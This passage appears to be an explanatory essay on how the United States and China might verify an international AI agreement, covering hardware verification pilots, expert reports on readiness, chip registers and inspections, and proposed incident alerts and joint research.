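The most advanced tests of AI hardware are small. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on servers with H100 chips in a research cluster. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. This is a much better test than a demonstration by the developer, but the team doesn't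 have the budget of a government hiding a national project, and a few racks don't reproduce the problems of a cluster with 100,000 chips.

Most of the other evidence consists of designs and estimates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. Parshall's inspection figures come from a model, though it uses real data on American buildings. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of development. Ben Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report. They find that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, and that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two reports are closer than they seem, because Scher and Thiergart also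 think that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology.

If the United States and China signed an agreement in 2027, its monitoring would have to rely mainly on registers, production records, visits and people. Each side would learn much more about how many chips the other had and where they were, but only a little more about what the chips were being used for. An agreement that required notice of large training runs would be harder to check at first than one that only required both countries to declare their chips.

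The incident alerts that the two governments are discussing are much more modest. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. They would not reveal a hidden cluster, but they could give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information.

Researchers from both countries have begun to work together on the harder problem. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues set out three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They consider some mechanisms more mature than others and want research on them that both sides can trust. Joint research could show early on which checks each government would allow in its own data centers, which neither American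 nor Chinese engineers can find out alone.
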